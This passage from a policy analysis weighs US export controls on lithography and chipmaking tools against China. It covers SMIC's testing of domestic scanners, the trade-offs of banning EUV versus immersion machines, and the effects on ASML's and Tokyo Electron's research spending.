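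A lithography scanner improves only when a fab runs real wafers through it and reports the faults. SMIC is now doing this with Yuliangsheng's machine, which it has tested on 7-nanometre-class chips, according to a Financial Times report cited by TrendForce. Export controls are probably a large part of the reason, since SMIC could no longer buy ASML's machines for its advanced lines. Since the end of 2025, the Chinese government has also required that domestic tools make up at least half of the equipment for new fab capacity, and this may now influence fabs' purchases more than any foreign rule.

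Another test is whether Chinese companies have gained most where the controls were tightest, and the record fits this only partly. American rules of October 2022 tightly restricted deposition and etching tools, and Chinese suppliers now have over 40% of that market. Fabs making ordinary chips could still buy ASML's immersion machines, and Chinese lithography companies stayed small. But under the strictest control, on EUV machines, China has produced one prototype in seven years. Chinese companies also came to dominate solar cell manufacturing equipment without any export controls. CSIS concludes that the difficulty of a technology predicts China's progress better than the controls on it do.

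ORF Middle East takes the EUV prototype as a sign that pressure may speed up self-reliance. Huawei's part in the project looks like a response to American restrictions. But the prototype is weak evidence for the broader claim, because China had planned an EUV machine since 2015 and would presumably have tried to build one without the restrictions.

### Delay against substitution

The EUV ban delays Chinese production by much more than it could plausibly speed it up. With the machine it reportedly ordered in 2018 and others like it, SMIC could probably have been making 5-nanometre chips with EUV by the middle of the 2020s. On the AI Futures Project's dates, a Chinese equivalent will not arrive until the late 2030s. Even if the ban brought that equivalent forward by several years, China would have spent more than a decade without EUV production. Fedasiuk and Torres put Chinese AI chip capacity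 at 1–2% of the American-led supply chain's, though the EUV ban is only one of the causes.

A total ban on immersion machines looks like a worse trade-off. China has added more than 170 in about three years, or nearly 60 a year. If Aishengna made the 20 it planned for 2027, they would replace only about a third of a year's additions, and they would be inferior machines. The shortfall would hurt producers of ordinary chips first, since Huawei's suppliers already have enough scanners. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, so the ban would hardly limit them before about 2030. Meanwhile, every Chinese fab that wanted to expand would have a reason to test Aishengna's machines, which is the help Chinese lithography has lacked most.

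The case for a ban would be stronger if Chinese AI chip production were about to grow fifty-fold, because scanners would then be scarce. It would also be stronger if Moolenaar is right that ASML will lose the Chinese market whatever Congress does.

### Research budgets

ASML's research spending does not currently seem to depend on China. The company spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025, or 14% of its sales, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. In the second quarter of 2026, when China accounted for only 14% of system sales, ASML spent €1.3 billion on research, again 14% of its sales. That is an annual rate of €5.2 billion, about a tenth more than in 2025.

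If ASML lost the 14–15% of revenue that Dassen fears and cut research in proportion, it would spend about €0.75 billion less a year on research. But Dassen told investors in July 2024 that ASML plans around worldwide demand for wafers, and that it does not matter which country makes them. If so, fabs elsewhere would eventually buy many of the machines that China could not. This is more likely for advanced chips than for older ones, since CSIS finds that foreign companies are wary of competing with Chinese producers of older chips.

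Tokyo Electron has more reason to worry. In the year to March 2025, China provided roughly 40% of its sales, and it spent about ¥250 billion on research. If a ban halved its Chinese sales and it cut research in proportion to its total sales, it would spend about ¥50 billion less each year. Chinese competitors are already strong in the deposition, etching and cleaning tools it sells, so it could lose customers outside China to them years before ASML faces a serious Chinese rival.
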